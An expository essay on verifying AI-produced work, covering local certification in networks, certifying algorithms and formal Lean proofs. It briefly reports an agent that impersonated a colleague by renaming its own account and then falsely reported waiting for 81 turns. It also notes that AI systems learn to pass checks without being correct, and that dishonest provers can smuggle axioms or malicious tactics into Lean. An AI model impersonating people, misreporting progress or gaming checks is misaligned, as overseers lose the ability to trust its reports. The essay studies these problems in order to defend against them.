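# When local checks are enough to certify that AI-produced work is correct as a whole

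## What a local check is, and what it can miss

A *local check* is a test of only a small, bounded part of a piece of work. A referee does one when checking a single step of a proof, a programmer when reviewing one file of a colleague's change, and an editor when looking up one of a report's citations. But people nearly always want to know about a *global property*, which belongs to the work as a whole, such as whether the theorem follows or whether the program ever leaks data. Passing every local check sometimes guarantees the global property and sometimes is only weak evidence for it, depending on conditions that can be stated quite exactly.

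This question has become pressing because AI systems now produce more work, in longer pieces, than people can read in full. The best measurements come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI agents working alongside a developer raised the lines of code written by 741% but finished releases by only 20%. The three economists attribute the gap to the human stages in between, including review. Careful reading does not get faster as output grows. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies that advise against reviewing more than 200 lines an hour, and the median developer surveyed by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* spends six to ten hours a week on review. At 200 lines an hour, that developer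 can carefully review 1,200 to 2,000 lines a week.

It is less clear how reviewers cope. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company and asked some of them to compare the present with the time before AI assistance. Of those asked, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% said this happens less often. Similarly, 40% said they meet subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. Activity records suggest a different picture. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 655 firms. After a firm adopted AI coding agents, changes took 56.1% longer to win approval, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Records are better evidence than recollection, although Woodruff notes that firms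 that pay for this kind of analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Reviewers at those firms seem to have slowed down and kept reading, but even disciplined reviewers read one change at a time.

The *prover* is the person or AI that produces the work and any evidence for it. The *verifier* is the person or program that checks the work, usually with far less time or skill, and does not trust the prover. A good checking procedure has *completeness*, which means that a prover with correct work can always present it so that the verifier accepts. It also has *soundness*, meaning that the verifier rejects incorrect work, certainly or with high probability, however the prover presents it. A procedure needs both, because a verifier could achieve completeness by accepting everything or soundness by rejecting everything. The hard part is making soundness hold for every way the prover might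 present the work. A checklist that catches honest mistakes may fail against a prover who knows the checklist, and an AI system can learn to get past the checks without intending to deceive, because its training rewarded whatever passed.

### A colouring, a path and a ring

*Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2021) opens with two clean examples from the theory of computer networks, one of a local check that works and one of a local check that cannot. A network consists of nodes, which are like small computers, and links between them. Every node applies the same rule, using only its own data and that of its direct neighbours, and either accepts or raises an alarm. The network passes if every node accepts, so one alarm is enough to reject it.

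Suppose first that every node has a colour. The colouring is proper if no link joins two nodes of the same colour. To check this, each node compares its colour with its neighbours' colours, raises an alarm if any match, and otherwise accepts. Every node accepts a proper colouring, while an improper one has at least one link whose two end nodes both raise the alarm. This works for a network of any size, and no node needs to know the network's shape. It works because being proper is a condition on each link separately, and the nodes at its ends can check it.

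In a different task, the nodes have no colours, and the network is either a path (a line with two ends) or a closed ring. All the nodes should accept if the network is a path, and at least one should raise the alarm if it is a ring.

Every node on a ring has two neighbours, and so does every node in the middle of a path. If the nodes are otherwise identical, no local check can reject the ring and still accept long paths. All the nodes on the ring have the same view, so if one raises the alarm, they all do, and so do the nodes in the middle of a long path. Feuilloley shows that giving each node its own number does not help, and six nodes are enough to see why.

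1. Take the ring 1–2–3–4–5–6, with 6 linked back to 1.
2. Cut the link between 6 and 1. The result is the path 1–2–3–4–5–6, on which nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 have exactly the neighbours they had on the ring. A rule that accepts every path makes these four accept.
3. Restore that link and cut the one between 3 and 4. The result is the path 4–5–6–1–2–3. Here nodes 5, 6, 1 and 2 have the neighbours they had on the ring, and the rule must make these four accept as well.
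4. Restore the ring. Every one of its six nodes now has a view that it also had on one of the two paths, where it accepted. With the same rule and the same view, it accepts again. All six accept, and the ring passes as a path.

Telling the nodes how many of them there are does not help, since all three networks have six. Letting each node look a few links further helps only on shorter rings, because the same problem arises in a longer ring with the two cuts further apart.

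The reverse task, accepting every ring and rejecting every path, is easy, even though the networks and the views are the same as before. Any node with only one neighbour raises an alarm, which catches a path at its ends. But when a ring should have been a path, no node's view shows an error, because every stretch of a ring looks like a stretch of path. Local checks find errors that have a location, and this error has one only if the prover supplies more information, such as each node's distance from one end.

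Local checks can miss circular reasoning. Suppose lemma A rests on lemma B, B on C, and C on A. A referee who checks only whether each lemma follows from the one it cites will find three valid deductions, even though none of the lemmas has been proved.

Examples from the work of AI agents are less exact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues remark that no single step is a familiar kind of model error and that the damage comes from how the steps connect. This description fits the renaming less well, because a reviewer with a list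 of permitted actions would have stopped it. It fits the waiting better, because each of the 81 reports is sensible if the message reached Alex, and a reviewer who saw only the report would have no reason to doubt that it had.

### When each step is probably right

So far each part has been simply right or wrong. For most real work, a reviewer can at best say that a step is probably right, and the chance that the whole is right then depends on the number of steps. If all n steps must be right, and each is right independently with probability p, the whole is right with probability pⁿ. A prover who gets 99% of steps right will therefore produce a flawless 100-step argument only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the chance is already below 50% at 69 steps. To get all 100 steps right 95% of the time, the prover must average no more than about one error in 2,000 steps.

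The formula assumes that steps succeed independently, and it can be far off when they don't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The formula predicts that both succeed a quarter of the time. If both succeed exactly when the same coin lands heads, they both succeed half the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, they never both succeed. Nobody could distinguish these cases using only the success rates of the individual steps. In general, if n steps are each right with probability p, the probability that all are right is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero where that is negative. For 20 steps at 99%, the range is 80% to 99%, which is still informative. For 100 steps, it is 0 to 99%.

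The probability that every step is right is exactly the probability that the first step is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on, with each probability conditional on all earlier steps being right. This holds however the steps depend on each other. But people usually measure the average success rate of a step, which is a different number.

When errors cluster, pⁿ computed from average rates is too low, because the errors fall in fewer pieces of work and more of them are error-free. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Clustering of this size raises the chance of an error-free result only slightly. If a step's error rate depends only on whether the previous step was correct, a hundred steps are all correct about 4.3% of the time, against 3.5% for independent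 errors at the same average rate.

Elsewhere the gap is wide. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks, each involving requests to a simulated web service. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when given them individually, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20. The actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted only the final answer and the earlier results it depended on. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from correlated competence, meaning that a model that copes with the early part of a chain tends to cope with the later part too. Because pⁿ applies to work in which slips are unrelated and any one of them causes failure, it can be a poor forecast of how an AI agent will do on a long job.

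### Four questions

Whether a stack of passed checks certifies the whole comes down to four questions.

1. Target: is there an exact statement of what the work has to achieve?
2. Composition: if every part is correct, must the whole be correct?
3. Coverage: does the verifier check every part or, failing that, does the form of the work force any error to show in many places?
4. Reliability: how often does a single check give the wrong verdict?

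Both network examples have an exact target, because "proper colouring" and "path" are precisely defined. Even so, the colour check establishes only that this colouring is proper, not whether fewer colours would have been enough. Requests to an AI system are seldom so well defined, and reviewers notice. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

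The two examples differ in whether passing every local check guarantees that the whole is correct. A colouring is proper by definition if every link passes, but a ring is not a path, even though each of its neighbourhoods looks like part of one. The ring passes even when the target is defined exactly, every node is checked and no check contains a mistake. A second team of reviewers who saw only the same neighbourhoods would therefore pass it too, however careful they were. Reviewers could detect the ring only if they saw more of it at once or got more information from the prover.

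The colour check has full coverage because every node takes part, and it becomes unreliable if only some do. An inspector who checks 1,000 random links in a network of a million, where one link is bad, has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Human reviewers do not spread their attention evenly. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) analysed 330,000 proposed code changes from 182 GitHub projects and found that files placed later in a change had higher rates of bugs that escaped review, probably because reviewers start at the top and get tired.

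A computer comparing two colours is almost perfectly reliable, but a person or a language model reading a paragraph is not. The pⁿ calculation therefore applies to the verifier too. A reviewer who catches each error with probability 0.9, independently, has only a 59% chance of catching all the errors in a text with five. A second reviewer helps only if the two miss different errors. If each misses a fifth of the errors independently, one error in 25 gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, one in five still does. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this on code and documents with planted errors. A second model's review and a review of another kind together caught 56.7% of the errors, which was more than two reviews of that other kind caught but still left more than four in ten undetected.

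## Certificates that make a global property locally checkable

A ring can pass as a path because each of its nodes has a view that also occurs on some path. The prover can remove this ambiguity by supplying a *certificate*, which is extra information that lets local checks establish a global property. For the path, Feuilloley uses distances. The prover picks one end and tells every node how far it is from that end, so a path of six nodes carries the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each node reads its own number and its neighbours' numbers, and accepts only if it passes the test for its number:

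1. A node numbered 0 must have exactly one neighbour, numbered 1.
2. A node with a higher number d must have one neighbour numbered d − 1 and at most one other, numbered d + 1.

Every node on a correctly numbered path accepts, but on a ring at least one node rejects under any numbering, because a node with the smallest number always fails a test. If its number is 0, it fails the first test because it has two neighbours. If its number is higher, it fails the second test because it needs a neighbour with a smaller number, and no node has a smaller number. This holds however the prover chooses the numbers, even if the prover knows the tests and is trying to beat them.

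The same device prevents circular reasoning. If an author numbers the lemmas and each may cite only lemmas with lower numbers, then lemmas A, B and C cannot depend on one another in a circle. A referee can check that the rule holds by looking at each citation separately.

The numbers must be allowed to grow with the path. If the prover saves space by writing only the remainder of each distance on division by 3, a node in the middle of a long path checks that one neighbour is a step back in the cycle 0, 1, 2 and the other is a step forward. A ring of six nodes numbered 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 passes this check at every node. Any fixed number of bits fails in a similar way. With 8 bits there are 256 labels and 65,536 ordered pairs of labels, so a path of more than 200,000 nodes must have the same pair on two links that are at least three links apart. Joining the ends of the stretch between them makes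 a ring on which every node reads the same labels as it did on the path. This argument assumes that nodes cannot read their neighbours' identifying numbers, but Feuilloley describes a longer one that gives the same bound when they can. The certificate therefore needs a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of nodes. This is still small, since 20 bits are enough to number a million nodes.

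### Certificate size as a measure of locality

In general, a *local certification scheme* has two parts: a way for the prover to assign a string of bits to each node, and a rule V that every node applies to whatever lies within a fixed distance of it. The scheme is correct for a property if, for every network G,

G has the property ⇔ there is an assignment c such that V(G, c, v) = accept for every node v.

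The left-to-right direction of this statement is completeness, and the right-to-left direction is soundness, meaning that if G lacks the property, at least one node rejects under every assignment. The size of the scheme is the length of the longest certificate it needs on networks of n nodes. Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg introduced such schemes as *proof-labelling schemes*, in which a node reads only its own data and its direct neighbours' certificates. In *Locally Checkable Proofs* (2011), Göös and Suomela let nodes read everything within a fixed distance, including the links. Feuilloley notes that for most properties the two models need certificates of the same size up to a constant factor.

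He also suggests measuring how local a property is by the size of the certificates it needs, with smaller certificates meaning a more local property. The table gives the standard examples. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. A network is symmetric if some of its nodes can trade places without changing which places are linked.

| Property | Bits per node | What the certificate contains |
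|---|---|---|
| k colours are enough | order log k | The node's colour in a proper colouring |
| The marked links form a spanning tree | order log n | The root's identifier and the distance to the root |
| Three colours are not enough | at least order n²/log n | A map of the whole network, or something nearly as long |
| The network is symmetric | order n² | A map of the whole network |

In the previous section's example, the nodes already had a colouring to check. They cannot determine on their own whether a proper colouring exists. For instance, two colours are enough for a ring only if it has an even number of nodes, and nodes that see only their surroundings cannot tell a long even ring from a long odd one. If a prover gives each node a colour as its certificate, the nodes can verify the colouring with the same check as before. The certificate size does not depend on the size of the network.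 *Local certification of local properties* (2023) shows that, for k colours and a fixed viewing distance, certificates need at least order log k bits.

To certify that the marked links form a spanning tree, each node carries the name of a root and its distance from that root. Each node checks that its neighbours name the same root, and that its own distance is 0 only if it is that root. Every node other than the root also checks that, among its neighbours along marked links, exactly one is one step closer to the root and the rest are one step further away. If marked links formed a loop, the node on the loop with the greatest distance would have two neighbours that were no further from the root than itself, but the check allows only one. If the links formed two separate trees, one of them would not contain the named root.

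Such a tree can help certify other facts. If every node also records the number of nodes in its branch, each node can check that its count is one more than the sum of its children's counts, and the root's count is the size of the network. To certify that some node has exactly three neighbours, the prover roots the tree at such a node, which can count its own neighbours. In a connected network, any claim that a local pattern occurs somewhere therefore needs certificates of at most order log n bits.

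Certifying that a graph is symmetric takes large certificates because a lot of information has to pass through a narrow part of the graph. Here is Göös and Suomela's proof with numbers filled in.

1. Take a block of 100 nodes with no symmetry of its own. There are 4,950 possible links, so there are 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ ways to draw a block, and about 2⁴⁴²⁵ after counting blocks that differ only in their numbering once.
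2. Join two copies of a block X by a path of 100 nodes. The network is symmetric, since turning it end to end swaps the copies. If the two blocks differ, it is not symmetric.
3. Suppose nodes see one link away, and look at three consecutive nodes on the path. If their certificates hold fewer than about 4,425 bits in total, then two different blocks X and Y must lead the prover to write the same bits there.
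4. Join the X half of one network to the Y half of the other at these three nodes. Every node now has a view that it also had in one of the two symmetric networks, so all of them accept a network that is not symmetric.

At least one of the three nodes must therefore hold some 1,475 bits, in a network of 300 nodes where storing a distance takes only 9 bits. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the requirement. The bound for "three colours are not enough" comes from a similar splice, in which each half of the network encodes a set and a three-colouring exists exactly when the two sets share an element. Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026) proved in *Quantum Advantage in Local Certification of Graph Properties* that symmetry still requires certificates of order n² even when nodes may toss coins and exchange messages for any fixed number of rounds. Certificates made of quantum bits reduce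 the required size only to about n^(5/3).

### A map for every node

Any property of a connected network's shape that a computer can decide can be certified with at most order n² bits per node, where n is the number of nodes. The same scheme works for every such property. The prover gives every node a complete map of the network, labelled with the nodes' identifiers. Each node checks that its neighbours hold the same map and that its own links appear on it correctly. If all the checks pass, the map is accurate, and each node can work out from it whether the property holds.

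For a million nodes, the map takes about 500 billion bits, or 60 gigabytes, at every node. Each node must also work out for itself that three colours are not enough, because the map includes no proof of this, and no known method settles the question quickly for every large network. Communication is local, but each node must check the whole network, as if every reviewer were sent an entire report and asked to judge all of it.

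Nodes can also be allowed to see further than one link without seeing the whole network. Filtser and Fischer (2026), in *Near-Resolution of the Tradeoff Conjecture in Distributed Proof Labeling Schemes*, proved that if p bits are enough for nodes that see one link away, then about p/t bits are enough for nodes that see a distance of order t log n. The reduction depends on how far a node sees rather than how much of the network it sees. In some networks, every node sees a fixed share of the whole network within t links, yet the certificates still shrink by no more than a factor of order t. Feuilloley, Janoušek and colleagues (2024), in *Decreasing verification radius in local certification*, studied the effect of shortening the distance and found that for some properties, each link removed from a node's view multiplies the certificate size by roughly the number of neighbours a node has.

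### Why absence tends to cost more

Certifying that a network can be coloured with three colours takes two bits per node, while certifying that it cannot takes nearly as many bits as a full map of the network. Esperet and Zeitoun (2025), in *Reductions in Local Certification*, found the same imbalance in other problems. For instance, certifying that a closed tour visits every node exactly once takes order log n bits, while certifying that no such tour exists takes at least √n bits, up to a logarithmic factor. The gap can be smaller. Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors*, report that three labels are enough to certify that a network contains a loop, while certifying that it contains none takes a number of labels proportional to n, which can be written in order log n bits.

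The reason seems to be that a prover can exhibit something that exists, but has to rule out every candidate to show that nothing of the kind exists. Important exceptions include the claim that no route leads from node s to node t. The prover marks every node "near" or "far", with s near and t far, and each node checks that no link leads from near to far. One bit per node is enough, even if links work in only one direction, because this division rules out every route at once. With one-way links, certifying that a route does exist looks harder, and Göös and Suomela left open whether a constant number of bits can do it.

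Adding an opponent can also shorten the certificates needed to prove that something is absent. *On the Power of Alternating Local Certification with Constant-Size Certificates* (Montealegre, Ríos-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a *disprover*, who tries to make the nodes reject. To attack the claim that three colours are not enough, the disprover writes down a supposed three-colouring. If the claim is true, some link joins two nodes of the same colour, and the prover answers with a spanning tree rooted at one end of that link. This takes order log n bits instead of nearly n². For symmetry, *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016) obtains a similar reduction, from order n² to order log n, by letting the prover and disprover take turns. But soundness now depends on the disprover finding a three-colouring when one exists. If the disprover fails, the prover can point to the error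 in the attempted colouring and get every node to accept a false claim.

Parity shows how hard it can be to guess the certificate size a property needs. On a ring of n nodes, one bit per node is enough to certify that n is even, since the prover can alternate two colours, but certifying that n is odd takes order log n bits. For even n on general graphs, the straightforward scheme counts the nodes along a spanning tree, which also takes order log n bits. *The local complexity of certifying parity* (2026) gives a scheme that needs only three bits per node, provided that nodes have identifiers and can read the graph up to two links away. Two bits give the node's distance to a root, modulo 3. Each node other than the root takes as its parent the neighbour with the smallest identifier among those one step closer to the root. The third bit is 1 if the node and its descendants total an odd number,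 so the root must have 0 for n to be even.

A dishonest prover can make these parent links run in a circle, as in the ring numbered 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, so that there is no tree. The scheme is still sound. Each node checks that its bit equals 1 plus the sum of its children's bits, modulo 2. When these equations are added over all n nodes, the left side is the sum of all the bits, and the right side is n plus the bits of all nodes that have a parent. Nodes without a parent have bit 0, so the two sums of bits cancel and n must be even.

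### Getting more than one node to object

Soundness guarantees only that at least one node will reject an incorrect network, which is little use to an inspector who checks a few nodes at random. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud (2017), in *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes*, therefore require the number of rejecting nodes to be at least a fixed multiple of the number of nodes whose data would have to change to make the network correct.

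One of their examples is a network in which each node points to one neighbour or to none, and the pointers must not form a loop. Each node's certificate is again a distance, the number of steps to the end of its chain of pointers. If k nodes reject, deleting their pointers removes every loop, because every loop contains a node that rejects. So k changes are enough to repair the network, and a network that needs 10,000 changes must have at least 10,000 rejecting nodes. If that network has a million nodes, an inspector visiting them at random needs at most 100 visits on average to find one that rejects.

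Some properties admit no scheme of this kind, and whether one exists can depend on how the solution is written down. Take a path whose nodes should all point towards a single root, and suppose the left half points to the left end and the right half to the right end. About half the pointers must change, but each half is part of a correct solution, so with suitable certificates only nodes near the middle detect an error. If each node instead lists its neighbours in the tree, the same mistake is one missing link, and correcting two lists repairs it. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud show that spanning trees written as neighbour lists are error-sensitive with the usual certificates of order log n. Probabilistically checkable proofs go further and re-encode the work so that any error shows in many places.

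### Witnesses, multipliers and invariants

The same idea works far from networks. A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer together with a witness that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299 is 23. It is easy to check that 23 divides both, since 391 = 17 × 23 and 299 = 13 × 23. That no larger number divides both is a claim of absence, and checking it directly would mean trying the larger candidates. A certifying program also returns the numbers 4 and −3, for which

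4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23.

Any number that divides both 299 and 391 also divides the left side, so it divides 23 and cannot be larger than 23. The user needs to trust only this short argument and a few multiplications. A bug in the main program may produce a bad witness, but the checker will reject it.

Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and every such problem with an optimum has a witness of this kind. Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs, at a profit of 5 per table and 4 per chair. Each item takes a day's work, and there are 10 days. A table takes two planks and a chair takes one, and there are 16 planks. The goal is to maximise 5x + 4y subject to x + y ≤ 10, 2x + y ≤ 16 and x, y ≥ 0. A program proposes 6 tables and 4 chairs, for a profit of 46. To show that no plan does better, it supplies the multipliers 3 and 1. Adding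 three times the first constraint to the second gives 5x + 4y ≤ 46 for every permitted plan. These multipliers solve the *dual* problem, which is to find the smallest upper bound obtainable by combining the constraints. A theorem guarantees that this bound equals the best value.

Göös and Suomela use duality to certify a largest possible *matching*, a set of links no two of which share a node. If the nodes of a network can be coloured with two colours so that linked nodes always differ, the prover can mark one end of each matched link so that every link in the network touches a marked node. Any matching needs a different marked node for each of its links, and there are only as many marked nodes as matched links, so no other matching can be larger. This certificate takes one bit per node. The method can fail when two colours are not enough. In a triangle, the largest matching has one link,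 but two nodes must be marked to touch all three links, so the marks prove only that no matching has more than two links. Göös and Suomela show that on rings in general the certificate needs on the order of log n bits per node, where n is the number of nodes.

Programs with loops pose a similar problem, since a loop may run any number of times and nobody can check every run. A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. Suppose a program divides a whole number a by a positive whole number b by repeated subtraction. It starts with q = 0 and r = a, and as long as r is at least b, it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is that a = q × b + r and r is not negative. Three checks are enough:

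1. At the start, a = 0 × b + a.
2. A pass replaces q × b + r with (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which is the same number, and r stays non-negative because the program subtracts b only when r is at least b.
3. When the loop stops, r is less than b, so q is the quotient and r the remainder.

The second check covers every pass through the loop. None of the three checks shows that the loop stops. If b were 0, the invariant would hold after every pass, but the program would run forever. Proving that the loop stops requires another certificate, a whole number that decreases with every pass and cannot go below zero. Here r works because b is positive. The numbered path uses the same principle, because following the numbers down must lead to an end and a ring has no end.

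### "No case is missing"

AI systems often make claims that resemble the properties requiring long certificates. If a model reports a bug, it can supply an input that triggers it, and anyone can check the report by running the program on that input. There is no comparably simple certificate for a claim that a program has no bugs, that a proof has no missing case or that no earlier study has addressed a question. This does not by itself show that such claims need certificates nearly as long as the work itself.

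The theorems do not support that conclusion. They concern the worst networks of each size, with nodes that have information only from within a fixed distance. A reviewer can turn to any page of a report, run a search or compare two distant sections, and the report may be easier to check than the worst case. The reviewer's effort also depends on how hard the evidence is to follow, which a count of bits does not measure. The theorems also assume an exactly defined property, whereas "no relevant study is missing" has no agreed meaning until somebody says which studies count as relevant.

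The exceptions are a better guide to practice. The dividing line, the numbers 4 and −3 and the workshop's multipliers each show that something does not exist by supplying an object that rules it out. A tree of yes-or-no splits can similarly rule out gaps in a list of cases. Suppose an AI system produces refund rules and a claim that they cover every order. A flat list of twelve rules is hard to check for gaps. If the system instead splits orders into those returned within 30 days and all others, then splits each group by whether the item has been opened, and so on, a reviewer can check each fork separately. The two branches at each fork must be a condition and its exact negation, and every path must end in a rule. If all the forks pass, every order falls under a rule. The conditions must also be clear enough that two reviewers would sort the same order into the same branch. "Within 30 days"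 is clear enough if the rules specify when the count begins, but "in reasonable condition" has to be defined first.

A literature search usually has no such tree. The system can supply its queries and results, and a reviewer can rerun the queries, but this certifies only what those queries found. A missing study may use different words or be in a database that nobody searched.

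## Why checking every step of a formal proof is enough

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Nobody could try every candidate, but a finite proof rules them all out at once, so it serves as a kind of certificate. Most published proofs still need an expert reader because they leave out steps that seem obvious. A *formal proof* includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

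A formal proof is a finite list of lines. Each line either is an axiom, which the system takes as true, or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 has a formal proof that uses two axioms and one rule. In this proof, s(x) means the number after x, so 2 is s(s(0)) and 4 is s(s(2)). The axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), for all whole numbers x and y. The rule is that equals may replace equals.

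1. 2 + 0 = 2 (the axiom x + 0 = x, with x = 2)
2. 2 + s(0) = s(2 + 0) (the other axiom, with x = 2 and y = 0)
3. 2 + s(0) = s(2) (line 2, with 2 + 0 replaced by 2, as line 1 allows)
4. 2 + s(s(0)) = s(2 + s(0)) (the other axiom again, with y = s(0))
5. 2 + s(s(0)) = s(s(2)) (line 4, with 2 + s(0) replaced by s(2), as line 3 allows)

Line 5 is the theorem. A verifier can check it using only lines 3 and 4 and the replacement rule, without knowing what addition means.

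Checking every step guarantees that the theorem is true if the axioms are true and every rule preserves truth, meaning that it produces only true lines from true lines. If some line were false, there would be a first false line. It could not be an axiom, so a rule must have produced it from earlier lines, which are all true because they come before the first false one. But a rule that preserves truth cannot produce a false line from true lines. So every line is true, including the last one, which is the theorem.

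This is a proof by induction on the number of lines, so it works for formal proofs of any length. As with the numbered lemmas, circular reasoning is impossible because a line may use only earlier lines. Many systems also let a proof make assumptions, and the same argument then shows that each line is true whenever the assumptions it depends on are true.

The rules have to preserve truth in every case, or a proof can reach a false conclusion, as a familiar trick from school algebra shows. Suppose a = b. Multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab, subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², and factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, which becomes 2 = 1 if a and b are both 1. Every step is valid except the cancellation, which preserves truth only when the cancelled factor is not zero. In a formal system, the cancellation rule therefore requires an earlier line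 stating that the factor is not zero. No such line is available here, so the check fails at the cancellation.

A false line also makes it possible to prove other false statements. For example, subtracting 1 from both sides of 2 = 1 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number n gives n = 0, so all numbers are equal. In the usual systems of logic, one contradiction is enough to prove every statement. So if a proof assistant accepts a proof of any falsehood, even an unimportant one, it is an emergency for its developers.

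Rejecting a proof establishes less than accepting one, because the theorem may still be true and even provable in some other way. It may also be true but have no proof in the system, since Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of this kind that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

### How a proof assistant divides the work

Few people write formal proofs line by line. They use a *proof assistant*, software in which a machine can check every inference. According to Hales, Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. In Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves, and a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A holds. This short Lean proof shows that C holds:

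```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop)
    (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (a : A) : C := by
  apply g
  apply f
  exact a
```

The last three lines are *tactics*, commands that help build a proof. Here they work backwards from the goal, C. Since `g` turns a proof of B into a proof of C, `apply g` changes the goal to B. Similarly, `apply f` changes the goal to A, and `exact a` supplies the assumed proof of A. Lean assembles a proof object from these commands, which is essentially the expression `g (f a)`.

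The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks inferences, goes through this object from the inside out. The function f takes a proof of A, and a is one, so f a is a proof of B. The function g takes a proof of B, and f a is one, so g (f a) is a proof of C. The kernel would reject f (g a), because g takes a proof of B and a is a proof of A.

Tactics can also run long searches. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves that "p and q" implies "q and p" in three ways: with a few simple tactics, by writing the proof object directly, and with a single call to `grind`, a tactic that searches for a proof automatically. The kernel checks the resulting object the same way each time. If a tactic has a bug, the kernel will usually reject the object it produces, so the user loses some time but does not end up with a false theorem.

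An AI system can therefore replace the tactic or the mathematician without anyone having to trust it. It can guess, or fail ten thousand times, because only the final proof object matters. Anthropic showed this on a large scale with Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote the formal proof, about 13 million lines of Lean, in eleven days. Humans set some priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

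Google DeepMind applied the same division of labour to software. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proving security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor's instructions and the properties to prove. At the 200 lines an hour that studies of code review recommend, a person could read the trusted lines in 130 hours, but reading the proofs would take 32,500 hours. A kernel cannot check whether the trusted lines state what people meant.

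Checking every step is practical because each check takes little computation. One of Lean's newer kernels checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. The largest proofs are still hard to check on ordinary computers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the author's own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. The proof did compile on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, to which Anthropic gave the author temporary access.

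The pⁿ calculation applies only weakly to kernels. A human referee who misses one error in a thousand may miss a different one tomorrow, but a kernel normally returns the same result for the same proof. Its mistakes come from bugs, and a bug matters only if a proof triggers it. If an honest author writes a long proof, the kernel is not much more likely to accept it wrongly than a short one that uses the same features of Lean. But a dishonest prover can search for bugs, and needs only one to get an invalid proof accepted.

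### What the user still has to trust

The induction argument assumes that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, and no kernel can check that assumption. Lean's logic is a type theory, while most mathematicians are used to set theory, usually with the axioms known as ZFC. Work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if ZFC remains so after the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Some trust is unavoidable here, because Gödel also showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

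Axioms can also enter through the proof itself, because Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) uses it to close the goal 2 = 2, and it would close any other goal too. Lean's editor puts a double tick next to a proved theorem, but not next to one whose own proof contains `sorry`. The tick is a local check, so a theorem still gets one if its only gap is in a lemma it relies on.

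The command `#print axioms` closes this gap by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a manual page from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, three standard axioms may appear on the list. If any proof the theorem relies on is unfinished, `sorryAx` appears too. The list also includes any axiom the proof uses that an author has declared. An author could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept that proof. Another possible entry shows that the proof relied on compiled code for a calculation, so the user must also trust Lean's compiler.

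The build process is harder to secure. Tactics are programs, and building somebody else's project runs them on the user's computer, where they could change how Lean reads the theorem or attack the computer itself. The manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed among the malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool for which the user writes the theorem in a "challenge" file and the prover supplies a "solution". Lean FRO's *Comparator* explains how the tool handles the two files:

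1. It builds the solution inside a sandbox, which limits what the prover's code can change, and exports the proof as data.
2. It compares the theorem in the solution with the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
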